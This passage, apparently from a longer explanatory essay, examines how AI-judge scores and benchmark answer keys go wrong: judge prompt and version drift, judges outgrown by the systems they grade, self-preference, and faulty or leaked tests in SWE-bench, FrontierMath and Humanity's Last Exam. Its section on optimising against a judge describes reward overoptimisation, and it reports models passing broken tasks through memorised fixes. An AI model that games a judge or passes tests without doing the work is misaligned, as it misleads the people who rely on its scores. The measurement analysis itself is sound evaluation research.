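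The judgment matters for measurement because it describes a target with more than one honest answer. If any rate from 2.74% to 2.77% was honest on a given morning, a submitter who always picked the end of the range that suited a trader would bias LIBOR without ever giving a number that was false on its face. Checking quotes one at a time could not catch this, but a test over many days might, because an honest submitter's choices within the range would not keep following the trader's position.

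### The signals and the data each one needed

| Signal | Data needed | Who had the data |
|---|---|---|
| Banks bidding above their own quotes | A bank's bids and its quote for the same day and maturity | Brokers and funding desks |
| An insider's admission | Someone on the panel willing to talk | The New York Fed, from April 2008 |
| Quotes too low for the price of default insurance | Each bank's quotes and CDS prices, plus a safe interest rate | Anyone who paid for market data |
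| Nearly identical quotes | Each bank's daily quotes, and other short-term rates for comparison | Anyone who paid for market data |
| A jump under scrutiny | The daily fix, the dates of news stories, and market expectations of Fed policy | Anyone who paid for market data |
| LIBOR below rates it should exceed | A second borrowing rate, preferably from binding bids or real loans | Partly public; rates on real loans were scarce |
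| Clustering at the pivotal quotes | Several years of each bank's daily quotes | Anyone who paid for market data |
| Requests from traders and orders from managers | Internal emails, messages and recorded calls | The banks, and later the regulators |

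## How AI judges go wrong

An AI judge's scores can move away from the truth even though it lacks the motives of LIBOR's panel banks, which misreported to protect their reputations or help their traders. A provider or an evaluator can change the judge, and the systems it grades can become too good for it to grade. The judge can also give higher marks to answers like its own, and developers can train or select systems to get high marks from it.

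### How a judge produces a score

A judge is usually a general-purpose language model given a prompt that contains the question, the answer to grade and instructions, often with a rubric listing the qualities that count. In single scoring, the judge returns a number for each answer. Under the standard prompt in *Who Drifted* (2026), for example, the judge scores each rubric item on a whole-number scale from 0 (worst) to 4 (best).

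In a pairwise comparison, the judge sees one question with two answers and picks the better one, so the result is a win rate. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (Singh, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the dominant format. In mathematics benchmarks, the judge often also sees the stored answer and only has to decide whether the system's answer matches it.

The score therefore depends on the judge model, the wording of the prompt, the scale and the program that reads the judge's reply. Two teams that report using the same judge model may still have different reference standards.

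### When the judge changes

Prompts are easy to edit, and a team might well make its judge's prompt stricter because the judge seemed too generous. *Who Drifted* also includes a stricter version of its prompt, for the same model and the same 0-to-4 scale. It tells the judge to reserve 4 for flawless work, to penalise every error it notices and to choose the lower score when either of two could apply. Systems graded after such an edit would tend to look worse than equally good systems graded before it.

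Changing a judge's prompt can change its scores greatly. In *Prompt-Level Drift as an Operational Monitoring Problem*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, Zhu graded the same saved model outputs with successive versions of a judge prompt. In one group, ChatGPT judged eight outputs from Gemini, and their average score was 0 out of 10 with the first version, 8 with the second and 10 with the third. ChatGPT found that all eight outputs broke the required three-section format when it used the first version, but that none did when it used the other two.

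Eight outputs are too few to show how large such shifts usually are, but the judge scored the same eight each time, so the quality of the graded system can't explain the difference. Zhu also changed the prompts for the systems that produced the outputs. When these prompts made the format requirement less explicit, the number of outputs with a broken format rose from 8 of 48 to 34 of 48, and the average score fell from 7.69 to 2.75. This drop reflected a real change in the outputs, but someone who saw only the averages could not tell it from a drop caused by the judge prompt.

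Milder edits to a judge's prompt can also change its scores. *Who Judges the Judge?* (2025) removed the list of valid scores from a prompt but otherwise kept its meaning, and about 30% of the scores moved by one point. The paper still calls its system highly robust, partly because its estimates of each judge's reliability changed by less than 0.1 for half of the items, though that means they changed by at least 0.1 for the rest. If as many scores rise as fall, the average may hardly move, but a system that needs a 3 to pass could still fail because of the edit.

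Replacing the model is a bigger change, and it is hard to predict whether scores will rise or fall. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) tested the common assumption that newer judges are harsher. They had old and new versions of three open-weight models, whose files anyone can download and keep, score the same machine-learning research proposals. Qwen 3.6 was more lenient than Qwen 3.5 by about a third of a standard deviation. Gemma 4 was stricter than Gemma 3 on 48 proposals chosen as a test set, but on 220 others the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

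The third replacement, of Mistral-Small 3.1 by version 3.2, went worst. The new version gave 93% of 300 proposals the same score. Using its scores to select the best 30% of proposals would have changed 59% of the selection, and much of the new selection would have been arbitrary because so many proposals tied. The new version still wrote comments specific to each proposal, and when Zhang and Yang had it list defects without giving a score, its lists separated sound proposals from flawed ones at least as well as the old version's did. But it could no longer turn its comments into a useful score. Rewording the prompt restored part of the spread in scores, and on 48 pieces of code review the new version still distinguished good from bad, though it was more lenient than the old one.

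Zhang and Yang use these results to separate three kinds of change. Suppose an old judge gives four proposals scores of 2, 3, 3 and 4, an average of 3. A new judge might give them 3, 4, 4 and 5, which raises every score by one but keeps the order. It might instead give them 4, 3, 3 and 2, which swaps the best and the worst, or give all four a 3. In the last two cases the average is still 3, so an evaluator who checked only the average would miss the change. Adding or subtracting a constant corrects only the first kind of change.

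Replacing a judge with a better version can also make comparisons with earlier scores invalid. The new versions of Qwen and Gemma were both much better than the old ones at separating sound proposals from flawed ones, but that doesn't make their scores comparable with the old scores. The difference wasn't just due to what the newer models knew. When Zhang and Yang gave the old and new versions of these two judges the same packet of facts about each proposal, the gap between versions narrowed by only about 0.06 standard deviations, which could be due to chance.

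*LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) found a similar pattern in essay marking. All five version updates it examined changed how severe the judge was, with no consistent direction even within one model family. The study had predicted that severity would change but agreement with human marks would not, yet agreement also changed in four of the five updates. Chance-corrected agreement rose by 0.12 to 0.17 with one update of a Nova model and fell by 0.09 to 0.13 when Claude Sonnet 4.6 replaced Sonnet 4.5. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) found no consistent evidence that newer versions are better at judging whether a search result is relevant. Llama models improved fairly steadily, while Qwen models fluctuated.

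Evaluators can postpone these problems by staying on one version of a model, but only until that version is retired. *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications* (2026) examined models named in biomedical papers that had been retired or had a retirement date, and found that retirement came an average of 546 days, about 18 months, after the paper's publication. *MOSS* (2026), which describes a system for monitoring search and recommendations, warns that a provider can change the model behind a commercial service without notice.

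A change in the judge usually appears on a dashboard as a sudden shift in scores on a particular date. The shift affects many systems at once, including some that nobody has touched, and may be larger for some systems than for others if the new judge also ranks answers differently. When a judge has stopped telling answers apart, as Mistral-Small 3.2 did, the average may look normal while a histogram of individual scores has one tall bar and the number of ties jumps. If the provider changed the judge without notice, the evaluator's change log will have no entry for it. The quickest way to check is to regrade a fixed set of old answers.

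### When the answers become too hard to grade

A judge can also get worse while its model and prompt stay the same. *PromptOps* (2026) uses "judge drift" to mean that a fixed judge agrees less with the intended human verdicts as the cases it grades change. The cases may change because users behave differently, the application's rules change, or the systems being graded improve.

Ballon, Algaba and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Benchmarks Saturate When the Model Gets Smarter Than the Judge*, using Omni-MATH, a set of 4,428 olympiad-level problems. A mathematician reviewed every problem twice and edited 647, for instance to restore missing information. The mathematician also tagged 247 as unsuitable for a judge that only compares final answers, because they ask for a proof or an estimate, rely on a picture, or are flawed in some other way. That left 4,181 untagged problems. The revised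 set is called Omni-MATH-2.

Five leading models answered the 4,181 problems, and two judges, Omni-Judge and GPT-5 mini, compared the same answers with the stored ones. Omni-Judge is a cheap open model that the Omni-MATH team had trained for this purpose.

| Model | Score from Omni-Judge | Score from GPT-5 mini | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 87.0% | 86.9% | +0.1 |
| GPT-5 | 83.5% | 84.5% | −1.1 |
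| Gemini 3 Pro | 83.4% | 89.9% | −6.5 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 77.5% | 83.0% | −5.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 74.9% | 79.3% | −4.4 |

When Omni-Judge graded the answers, Gemini 3 Pro ranked third, 3.6 points behind Kimi K2 Thinking. When GPT-5 mini graded the same answers, Gemini 3 Pro ranked first, 3.1 points ahead of Kimi K2 Thinking. A buyer choosing between the two models could have reached opposite conclusions depending on which judge was used.

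Ballon and colleagues then divided the problems into four difficulty tiers. Omni-Judge scored Gemini 3 Pro 3.3 points lower than GPT-5 mini did on the easiest tier and 12.0 points lower on the hardest. The difference grew from 3.1 to 9.7 points for DeepSeek v3.2 and from 2.5 to 6.7 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. For the other two models, it changed direction. Omni-Judge scored GPT-5 2.3 points lower than GPT-5 mini did on the easiest tier but 2.3 points higher on the hardest, and its score for Kimi K2 Thinking went from 1.5 points lower to 3.9 points higher.

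Two judges can give similar totals while disagreeing on many individual answers. For GPT-5, the totals from Omni-Judge and GPT-5 mini differ by only 1.1 points, or about 44 answers, but the judges disagreed on 338. Omni-Judge must have failed about 190 answers that GPT-5 mini passed and passed about 150 that GPT-5 mini failed, so most of the disagreements cancelled out in the totals.

To find out which judge was wrong, two mathematicians checked 100 of the 338 disagreements. In 14 cases, the problem or its stored answer was faulty. With dataset errors excluded, Omni-Judge was wrong in 81 of 84 cases (96.4%), mainly because it misjudged whether two expressions were equivalent. That rate applies only to answers on which the judges disagreed. If the sample is typical, Omni-Judge graded about 270 of GPT-5's 4,181 answers incorrectly (6.5%), plus any on which both judges made the same mistake.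 The mathematicians checked only GPT-5's answers, so we can't make the same estimate for Gemini 3 Pro, where the judges' totals differed most.

One misjudged answer was to a problem about a cone-shaped flask of water. The water is 1 inch deep when the flask stands on its base and 2 inches deep when it is upside down, and the task is to find the height of the cone. The stored answer is 1/2 + √93/6, and GPT-5 answered (3 + √93)/6. Since 3/6 equals 1/2, these are the same number, about 2.11 inches. Omni-Judge marked the answer wrong, citing a mistake in handling the formulas. GPT-5 mini rewrote 1/2 as 3/6 and marked the answer correct.

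That error is elementary, but others are much harder to avoid. In another problem, the stored answer is the sum, for *i* from 1 to *n*, of the smaller of *n* + 1 − *i* and 2*i* − 1. GPT-5 gave the formula *n*(*n* + 1)/3, rounded up. The two match for *n* = 4, where the sum is 1 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 7 and the formula gives 20/3, which rounds up to 7. One example doesn't prove that they always match, and the mathematicians used a group of AI models to help them confirm it. Omni-Judge rejected the formula because it looked different from the sum. Grading an answer like this requires some of the same mathematics as finding it, which helps explain why a weak judge has more trouble as the problems get harder.

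GPT-5 mini, the better judge, could also go wrong. One problem asks for all pairs of positive whole numbers (*m*, *n*) for which *mn* − 1 divides *m*² + *n*². The stored answer lists only four pairs, but GPT-5 correctly described an infinite family that includes (9, 2), where 85 divided by 17 is 5. GPT-5 mini followed its instructions to treat the stored answer as correct and marked GPT-5's answer wrong. Omni-Judge accepted GPT-5's answer, but for the wrong reasons.

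Both judges also did badly on the problems the mathematician had set aside. For 28 of the 61 problems that came with a picture, GPT-5 correctly replied that it did not have enough information. GPT-5 mini marked all 28 replies wrong, and Omni-Judge marked 27 wrong. On one estimation problem, GPT-5's estimate deserved 18.44 points out of 20 under the contest's scoring rule, but Omni-Judge marked it wrong because it did not equal the exact answer.

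Omni-Judge is a specialised judge that was fine-tuned, meaning trained on examples of grading. Singh and colleagues tested whether fine-tuned judges in general can cope with answers from newer models. They fine-tuned three models as judges, using three training methods for each. They then collected answers to olympiad-style maths problems from an older, weaker group of models, which were right 17% to 26% of the time, and a newer, stronger group, which were right 42% to 50% of the time. Each test item paired a right answer with a wrong one from the same model, and the judge had to pick the right one.

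All nine judges trained on the older models' answers did worse on the newer models' answers, by 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points. At least part of this loss came from a mismatch between the answers the judges had trained on and the ones they were grading. When Singh and colleagues trained the judges on newer answers instead, accuracy on newer answers rose in all nine cases, by 0.3 to 7.6 points. Eight of the nine retrained judges also did better on the newer answers than on the older ones, so the newer answers can't have been inherently much harder to judge.

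Retraining did little harm to the judges' grading of old systems. Their accuracy on the older answers was between 3.3 points lower and 2.1 points higher than that of judges trained on those answers. New questions were a larger problem. Judges mostly did worse on questions that had not appeared in their training, in one case by 10.2 points, even when the answers came from the same group of models. An evaluator who refreshes a benchmark's questions to avoid contamination may therefore make a fine-tuned judge less accurate. The judges were fairly small, with 8 to 24 billion parameters, and Singh and colleagues simulated the passage of time by grouping models by strength. The losses may differ in size for a large general-purpose judge, but their direction was consistent enough that it would be unwise to assume a judge tested on last year's answers still works on this year's.

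This kind of drift usually appears gradually. The best systems' scores level off below 100% and bunch together, which looks like a benchmark nearing its ceiling or a field whose progress is stalling. The signs are clearer if the dashboard separates easy items from hard ones. A stronger judge will then disagree with the old one most on the hard items, and the ranking of the top systems may depend on which judge the evaluator uses.

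### When the judge favours its own answers

A judge shows self-preference when it rates its own answers higher than they deserve. This is hard to measure because a good model's answers may actually be better. Suppose model A, acting as the judge, gives its own answers an average of 8 and model B's answers an average of 7. If several unrelated judges put A ahead by only half a point, the other half-point is an estimate of A's self-preference, though the other judges may have biases of their own.

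*The shelf life of LLM findings* (Queen and Zou, 2026) provides recent evidence that AI judges still favor their own outputs. Queen and Zou repeated the tests behind 50 widely cited findings about language models on 20 models from eight developers, released between July 2024 and September 2026. For each finding, they fitted a trend line and compared the effect's size in September 2026 with its size in the original paper. They counted a finding as expired if no more than a fifth of the original effect remained. By that rule, 44% of the findings had expired and another 34% had weakened. Judges' self-preference was one of only three findings that had grown stronger.

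The preference for longer answers, another well-known bias of AI judges, had weakened but not disappeared. Yang and colleagues similarly found that stronger judges are less biased towards long answers and answers in a particular position, but still somewhat biased. The weaker preference for long answers doesn't show that better models will cure self-preference. Self-preference was stronger than in the original paper, but it could still be small, so an evaluator can't use this result to decide how many points to subtract from a model that graded itself.

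Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) describes a separate study in which Jinming Yang and colleagues tested 20 models and found that greater capability did not reduce self-preference and could make it worse. If this holds generally, choosing the most capable judge won't remove the bias, and that judge could be a poor choice when its own answers are among those it grades.

Other recent results are less worrying. *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (2026) had five models propose ideas for experiments and predict how well the ideas would work. It compared each model's prediction for its own idea with the other four models' predictions for that idea, adjusting for some models being more optimistic than others, and found no evidence of self-preference. The comparison is careful, but the result may not carry over to judging which of two essays is better, where a model's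 taste in prose may matter more. The paper also notes that part of the self-preference in earlier studies disappears once researchers control for the quality of the answers and of the judge.

Garg (2026), in *Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?*, had models trained to have different characters score the same stories. A judge's character changed the scores it gave, but judges only slightly favoured stories written by models with the same character or from the same family. A judge can thus have strong preferences without much favouring similar models, and those preferences would still distort a comparison between systems with different styles.

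These studies suggest that self-preference is real but depends heavily on the task. Zhang and Yang note that earlier work found a judge can also favour systems related to it. But a shared origin doesn't guarantee favouritism. In the Omni-MATH-2 results, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 both come from OpenAI, yet when GPT-5 mini replaced Omni-Judge, GPT-5's score rose by only 1.1 points while Gemini 3 Pro's rose by 6.5. The judge there had to compare an answer with a stored one, which leaves less room for the judge's preferences than an open-ended question does.

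Self-preference shows up when an evaluator changes the judge. Systems from one developer do well when that developer's model is the judge and lose some of their advantage when another developer's model replaces it, though the scores may otherwise be stable. The bias is hardest to notice when a company uses a single judge for everything, or when it moves its product and its judge to the same model family at once. After such a switch, the product's score may rise because the product has improved, because its answers now suit the judge, or both.

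### When developers optimise against the judge

Developers who select for high scores can end up with systems that have learned what the judge tends to reward. They may train a model to produce high-scoring answers, or generate many candidates and keep the one with the highest score. Carried too far, either method leads to overoptimisation, in which the judge's score keeps rising while true quality falls.

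The classic measurements are in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) by Gao, Schulman and Hilton, then at OpenAI. A reward model is a judge whose numerical scores for answers are used in training. Collecting human ratings at every stage would have cost too much, so the researchers treated one large reward model's scores as the truth and trained smaller reward models to imitate them. They then optimised a language model against one of the smaller models, the proxy, and tracked its scores from both the proxy and the large model.

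They measured the amount of optimisation by a distance *d*, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised model and the original. KL divergence is a standard measure of how different two probability distributions are, so *d* is larger when the optimised model's outputs have moved further from the original's. When the developer generates *n* answers and keeps the one the proxy scores highest, the true score follows

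*R*(*d*) = *d*(*α* − *βd*)

and when the developer trains the model by reinforcement learning, it follows

*R*(*d*) = *d*(*α* − *β* log *d*).

Here *R* is the improvement in the true score over the original model. The constants *α* and *β* depend on the proxy and differ between the two formulas. Roughly, *α* describes how quickly quality improves at first, and *β* describes how strongly the proxy's errors pull it back down.

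For keeping the best of *n* answers, *d*² = log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, where log is the natural logarithm. With the invented constants *α* = 1 and *β* = 0.25, for example, the true score peaks at *d* = 2, which corresponds to choosing from about 147 answers.

| Answers to choose from | Distance *d* | True improvement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 10,000 | 2.87 | 0.81 |

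Choosing from 10,000 answers gives a slightly worse result than choosing from 10, although the proxy's score for the chosen answer is higher on average. With *β* = 0.1, the peak would be at *d* = 5, which takes far more than 10,000 answers to reach, so a developer who stopped at 10,000 would never see a decline. Gao, Schulman and Hilton found that larger proxies, and proxies trained on more data, generally allowed more improvement before the decline.

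The shape of these curves is now a more useful lesson than the particular numbers. The models were small by today's standards, and the "truth" was another model, which gives far more consistent verdicts than people do. The formulas describe those experiments, so an evaluator would need to measure *α* and *β* again before using them to calculate a safe amount of optimisation for a modern judge.

More recent evidence suggests that light optimisation need not do much harm. Zhang and Yang tested six rounds of revision against a judge, with no memory between rounds, and did not detect moderate or large gains specific to that judge. This is compatible with the 2022 curves, because the proxy and the truth rise together at first, and six rounds may be too few to separate them. The result doesn't cover heavy training against a judge, or systems that remember earlier attempts and their scores.

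Selection can build up even when no single step looks excessive. A team that tries 150 versions of a system over a year and releases whichever scores best each time has been selecting for its judge's preferences all year. Averaging each version's score over thousands of test questions reduces the effect of luck but not of the judge's consistent biases, such as favoring long answers.

This pattern looks more like success than any other an evaluator might see. The judge's score rises smoothly with each release, and there is no obvious point at which something went wrong. If the dashboard also includes a measure that the developers haven't optimised for, such as ratings from people outside the project or the rate of user complaints, that measure stops improving or gets worse while the judge's score keeps rising. Without such a measure, an evaluator can't tell from the dashboard whether the system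 is improving or only getting better at scoring well with the judge.

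## How answer keys and test suites go wrong

A fixed answer key grades the same answer the same way every time and, unlike an AI judge, doesn't favor long or familiar prose. But its mistakes remain for as long as the key is used. Some entries are wrong from the start, and nobody notices while the systems being graded are too weak to get those items right anyway. Some tests reject correct solutions their writer didn't anticipate, and others pass solutions that don't work. Questions and answers also leak into training data, and some answers become outdated as facts change.

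### Tests that reject working code

SWE-bench, a coding benchmark from 2023, builds its tasks from problems that were reported and fixed in 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets the report and the code as it stood before the fix, and has to write its own fix. Two sets of tests are then run. The first set fails on the old code and should pass once the bug is gone, and the second checks that nothing else has broken. The model has to pass every test without seeing any of them.

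The developers wrote the tests to check one particular change, so the tests may reject other changes that solve the same problem equally well. In 2024 OpenAI asked expert software engineers to review 1,699 of the tasks for unfair tests and vague descriptions, with three engineers independently reviewing each task. OpenAI kept 500 tasks as SWE-bench Verified, and scores on that set became standard in announcements of new models.

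By early 2026 progress on it had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models' limitations. It ran its o3 model 64 times and selected the 138 tasks that o3 did not solve consistently. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked any problem they reported. In February 2026 OpenAI reported that 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%) had faults that made them extremely difficult or impossible even for the most capable model or person.

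About 49 of the 82 had tests that required some detail missing from the description. One of them concerns Pylint, a tool that checks Python code and can also draw diagrams of it. The task is to make the diagrams show the data types that programmers have declared. The developer who made the original change happened to add a function called `get_annotation`, and the tests import that function by name. A model that solves the problem another way, or gives the function another name, fails with an import error before the tests check what its code does.

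About 26 more had tests for things the description left out. In one, the original developer had fixed three bugs in a function from SymPy, a mathematics library. The tests check all three fixes, but the task describes only one bug, so models often failed even though they had fixed that one correctly.

It is hard to see that a test rejects a good solution until somebody has written that solution, so the engineers of 2024 weren't necessarily careless. By 2026, models had written many such solutions.

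### Why 59% of the audited tasks is about 16% of the benchmark

OpenAI found flaws in 59.4% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks it audited, but it had picked tasks that models repeatedly failed because those were the most likely to have faulty tests. The audit found 82 bad tasks, or 16.4% of the full set of 500. Applying the 59.4% rate to the full set would give 297 bad tasks, a number the audit does not support.

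The 16.4% is a minimum, because this audit did not cover the other 362 tasks. Since o3 solved those consistently, their tests must accept at least one solution. But these tests might still be too lax and accept solutions that don't work, which an audit of failures is unlikely to find. Some might also be too strict, but passable for a model that has memorized the original fix.

Even 16.4% is a lot for a benchmark whose best score was 80.9%. If all 82 tasks had been impossible, no model could have scored more than 83.6%. Errors in the benchmark may therefore largely explain why progress in AI coding seemed to slow.

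### Fixes that models had memorised

GPT-5.2 passed the tests for 31 tasks that OpenAI had identified as almost impossible, worth up to 6 percentage points on a 500-task benchmark. In OpenAI's example, from the website framework Django, the tests require a parameter called `edit_only` that the task description does not explicitly ask for. Its reasoning included a reference to Django adding a parameter of that name around version 4.1 or 4.2, which GPT-5.2 could have learned from Django's release notes.

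OpenAI then searched for contamination more systematically by having GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview. For each task, GPT-5 received the description, the original fix and the tests, and had 15 turns to get the other model to reveal what it had memorized. One judge model rated how much task-specific information the tested model revealed, and for the strongest cases another judge checked that GPT-5's questions had not disclosed too much.

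All three models had seen particular fixes in training and memorised details of them. Claude Opus 4.5 named the file and function that a developer had changed in Astropy, an astronomy library, and quoted a comment from the code word for word. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of a fix to Django's username check, including the line numbers, when given only the task's identification number. OpenAI did not report how many of the 500 tasks each model remembered, so nobody can use these examples to work out how many points to take off a model's score.

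Contamination also changes the effect of a test that is too strict. On its own, such a test makes scores too low. But a model that has memorised the original fix uses the function name `get_annotation`, so it passes where an equally good programmer would fail. Two models of equal skill can then get different scores because one of them saw more of Pylint's history in training. OpenAI found evidence that models that had seen a problem were more likely to solve it because they had information missing from the description.

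### The same faults in the replacement

OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026 and recommended that other developers use SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark with longer and more realistic tasks. SWE-Bench Pro seemed to have leaked less, since the search for contamination found fewer and milder cases and no model could reproduce a complete fix. But its makers had built it in much the same way, by extracting tasks automatically from the histories of software projects. The pass rate of leading models on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

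OpenAI audited this benchmark as well. An automated filter read the instructions, the models' attempts and the tests for every task, and flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. The flagged tasks then went through two separate reviews. In the first, AI agents ran the tests and studied how the attempts had failed, and a researcher made the final decision on each task. That review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In the second, five experienced software engineers reviewed each flagged task, and they judged 249 to be broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

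The agents could search a project's code for conventions that made a vague instruction clear enough. That may explain part of the difference between the two counts, since a description can look incomplete to someone who hasn't read the neighbouring files. When the agents did find a fault, the categories the engineers chose overlapped with theirs in 74% of cases.

SWE-Bench Pro may have been worse than SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark it replaced. Known faults affect between 27% and 34% of all tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, compared with at least 16% in SWE-bench Verified. The reported figures of 30% for SWE-Bench Pro and 59.4% for SWE-bench Verified are not directly comparable because they have different denominators. However, OpenAI screened every task in SWE-Bench Pro, so it had more chances to find faults there.

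The SWE-Bench Pro scores also show that models can pass broken tasks. A pass rate of 80.3% on 731 tasks means about 587 passes. If 200 tasks are broken, only 531 are sound, so at least 56 of the passes came from broken tasks. With the engineers' higher count of broken tasks, that minimum rises to 105.

A model can pass a task with an overly strict test by guessing or remembering the missing detail. Other broken tasks have tests that check too little of the requested feature, so an incomplete fix passes. The engineers picked this as the most common problem in 9.4% of the benchmark, or about 69 tasks, and the agents did in 4.1%, or about 30. The two reviews differed more on this category than on any other.

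Test suites therefore wrongly fail some fixes and wrongly pass others, but these errors may not cancel out, because they affect different systems. Lax tests raise the scores of models that write incomplete fixes, without helping models whose fixes are complete and careful. People are also less likely to notice lax tests, because they investigate failures much more readily than passes.

### Wrong answers in FrontierMath

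The SWE-bench tests had another purpose before anyone used them to grade AI. Questions and answers that experts write specifically for a benchmark might be expected to contain fewer errors. *FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024) introduced a benchmark of this kind from the research group Epoch AI. More than 60 mathematicians contributed new, unpublished problems that typically take a specialist hours or days. Each answer is a number or another mathematical object that a program can check, and other mathematicians reviewed every problem.

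The launch announcement also reported that second reviews of a random sample had found errors needing correction in about 1 problem in 20. These errors hardly mattered at first, because no model could solve more than 2% of the problems and nearly every failure was real.

Later estimates of FrontierMath's error rate stayed low for a long time. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025) cited the original release's estimate of 7%, reported known, uncorrected errors in 2% of problems, and assumed a rate of 10% to be safe. On 11 May 2026, Epoch AI announced in a notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch believed most of these flags were valid and went on to a full human review. According to the changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, version 2, released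 on 12 June, corrected 135 of the 350 problems and removed 12, so Epoch had found errors in 42% of them.

That is about eight times the first estimate. A random sample is the right way to estimate an error rate, so the first estimate was probably too low because the second reviewers missed errors. If a problem takes a specialist days to solve, checking its answer properly may take almost as long.

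The errors also misled people who reasoned carefully from the scores. In October 2025, Epoch estimated how much of FrontierMath the models of the time could solve given enough attempts. It ran GPT-5 32 times on the 290 private problems in the main set. The share GPT-5 had solved at least once rose from 29% after one run to 46% after 32, but each doubling of the runs added less than the one before. Epoch then gave GPT-5 another 100 attempts at each of ten unsolved problems, and all of them failed. Across every run of every model, the models had solved 57% of the problems at least once, and Epoch guessed that this figure would level off below 70%. After allowing 10% for errors, it concluded that about 20% of the problems were probably out of reach.

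A problem with a wrong stored answer looks the same as one that is far too hard, because a model will fail both however many times it tries. Since 42% of the benchmark had errors, many of the problems that seemed out of reach were probably faulty, and the extra 100 attempts could not have revealed this.

GPT-5.4 Pro's scores show how large the effect was. FrontierMath has a main set, Tiers 1–3, and a smaller set of research-level problems, Tier 4. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* gives the model's results on the old version, and Doroshenko (2026), in *AI Benchmark Digest*, lists those on the new one.

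| Problem set | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 50% of 290 | 82.5% of 285 |
| Tier 4 | 38% of 48 | 58.5% of 41 |

On Tiers 1–3, failures fell from about 145 to 50. If nothing else about the test changed, the benchmark caused roughly two thirds of the original failures, which is close to what the earlier formula for spurious failures predicts.

Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports similar model rankings on version 2 but higher scores across the board, with Claude Fable 5 first at 87% on Tiers 1–3 and 88% on Tier 4. A wrong entry in the answer key tends to fail every model that solves the problem, so it lowers all the good scores together. Version 1 was therefore mostly reliable for choosing between models, but anyone who used it to judge how much research-level mathematics they could do would have been far too pessimistic.

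Small differences between models are less reliable. The changelog of Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records repairs to two problems in January 2026. For one, the error was in the grading program, and regrading the saved answers gave credit to GPT-5 Pro, GPT-5.2 Pro and GPT-5.2 at three settings. The other problem was misstated. Epoch ran the corrected version on every model that had scored above 10% on Tier 4, and only GPT-5.2 Pro and GPT-5.2 at its "high" setting solved it. Each Tier 4 problem was worth about 2 points, so the two repairs raised GPT-5.2 Pro's score by about 4 points and did not change the scores of other developers' models.

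### Testing a secret benchmark for leaks

FrontierMath's problems are unpublished, which protects them from the usual route into training data. They could still enter it through OpenAI, which funded the benchmark and has exclusive access to much of it. For Tiers 1–3, OpenAI has all 290 private problems and the solutions to 237, while Epoch withholds the other 53.

If OpenAI's models had learned the solutions OpenAI holds, they should do better on those problems than on the rest. On version 1, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI holds and 42% of the others, but Epoch found that the difference was not statistically significant. On Tier 4, where OpenAI has 28 of the 48 problems, the difference went the other way. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the problems OpenAI has and 55% of those it doesn't, and that difference was not significant either.

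The test therefore gives no good evidence of a leak, but it can't rule one out. With only 53 withheld solutions, the result for Tiers 1–3 is compatible with anything from a disadvantage of about 5 points to an advantage of about 25. A benchmark with a larger secret portion would give a clearer answer. (The faulty problems in version 1 add some noise of their own.)

Keeping a problem secret also can't ensure that nobody has already published a way to solve it. GPT-5.4 Pro was the first model to solve one of the Tier 4 problems. According to Epoch's preliminary analysis, it seems to have found a 2011 preprint that let it skip much of the intended work. The mathematician who wrote the problem had not known about the preprint.

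### Questions chosen because models get them wrong

The way people select questions can concentrate errors that would otherwise be rare. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark of expert-level questions, now numbering 2,500, from the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI. To keep it difficult, the organisers tested submitted questions on leading models and rejected those the models could answer.

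Suppose experts submit 1,000 questions, 50 of which (5%) have a wrong answer in the key, and the organisers keep only the questions that models fail. The models answer 80% of the 950 sound questions correctly, so the organisers reject 760 and keep 190. On the other 50, a correct answer doesn't match the key, so the models appear to fail and all 50 stay in. The finished benchmark has 240 questions, and 21% of them have wrong answers in the key. The filter has roughly quadrupled the error rate without adding any errors. Human reviewers can then remove these questions, but only if they have time to check the answers.

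The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that experts reviewing questions for Humanity's Last Exam spent only a few minutes on each and did not have to check its accuracy in full. In 2025 FutureHouse, an organisation that builds AI agents for searching the scientific literature, noticed errors while testing its agents on the chemistry and biology questions. It used AI analysis and human experts to compare the text-only questions in those subjects with published research. For 29% of them, give or take 3.7 percentage points, it found peer-reviewed evidence that directly conflicted with the stored answer or the reasoning behind it. FutureHouse attributed the errors to the incentives the benchmark's makers gave question writers.

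A conflict with the literature doesn't always mean the stored answer is wrong. One question asks what snakeflies, a group of predatory insects, eat as adults. The answer's explanation ruled out some New Zealand species on the grounds that nobody had ever found a snakefly there. According to the *Encyclopedia of Insects*, people introduced snakeflies to New Zealand in the late 19th or early 20th century, but the insects did not establish themselves. So the explanation is wrong, but it may still be true that nobody has recorded a snakefly eating those species.

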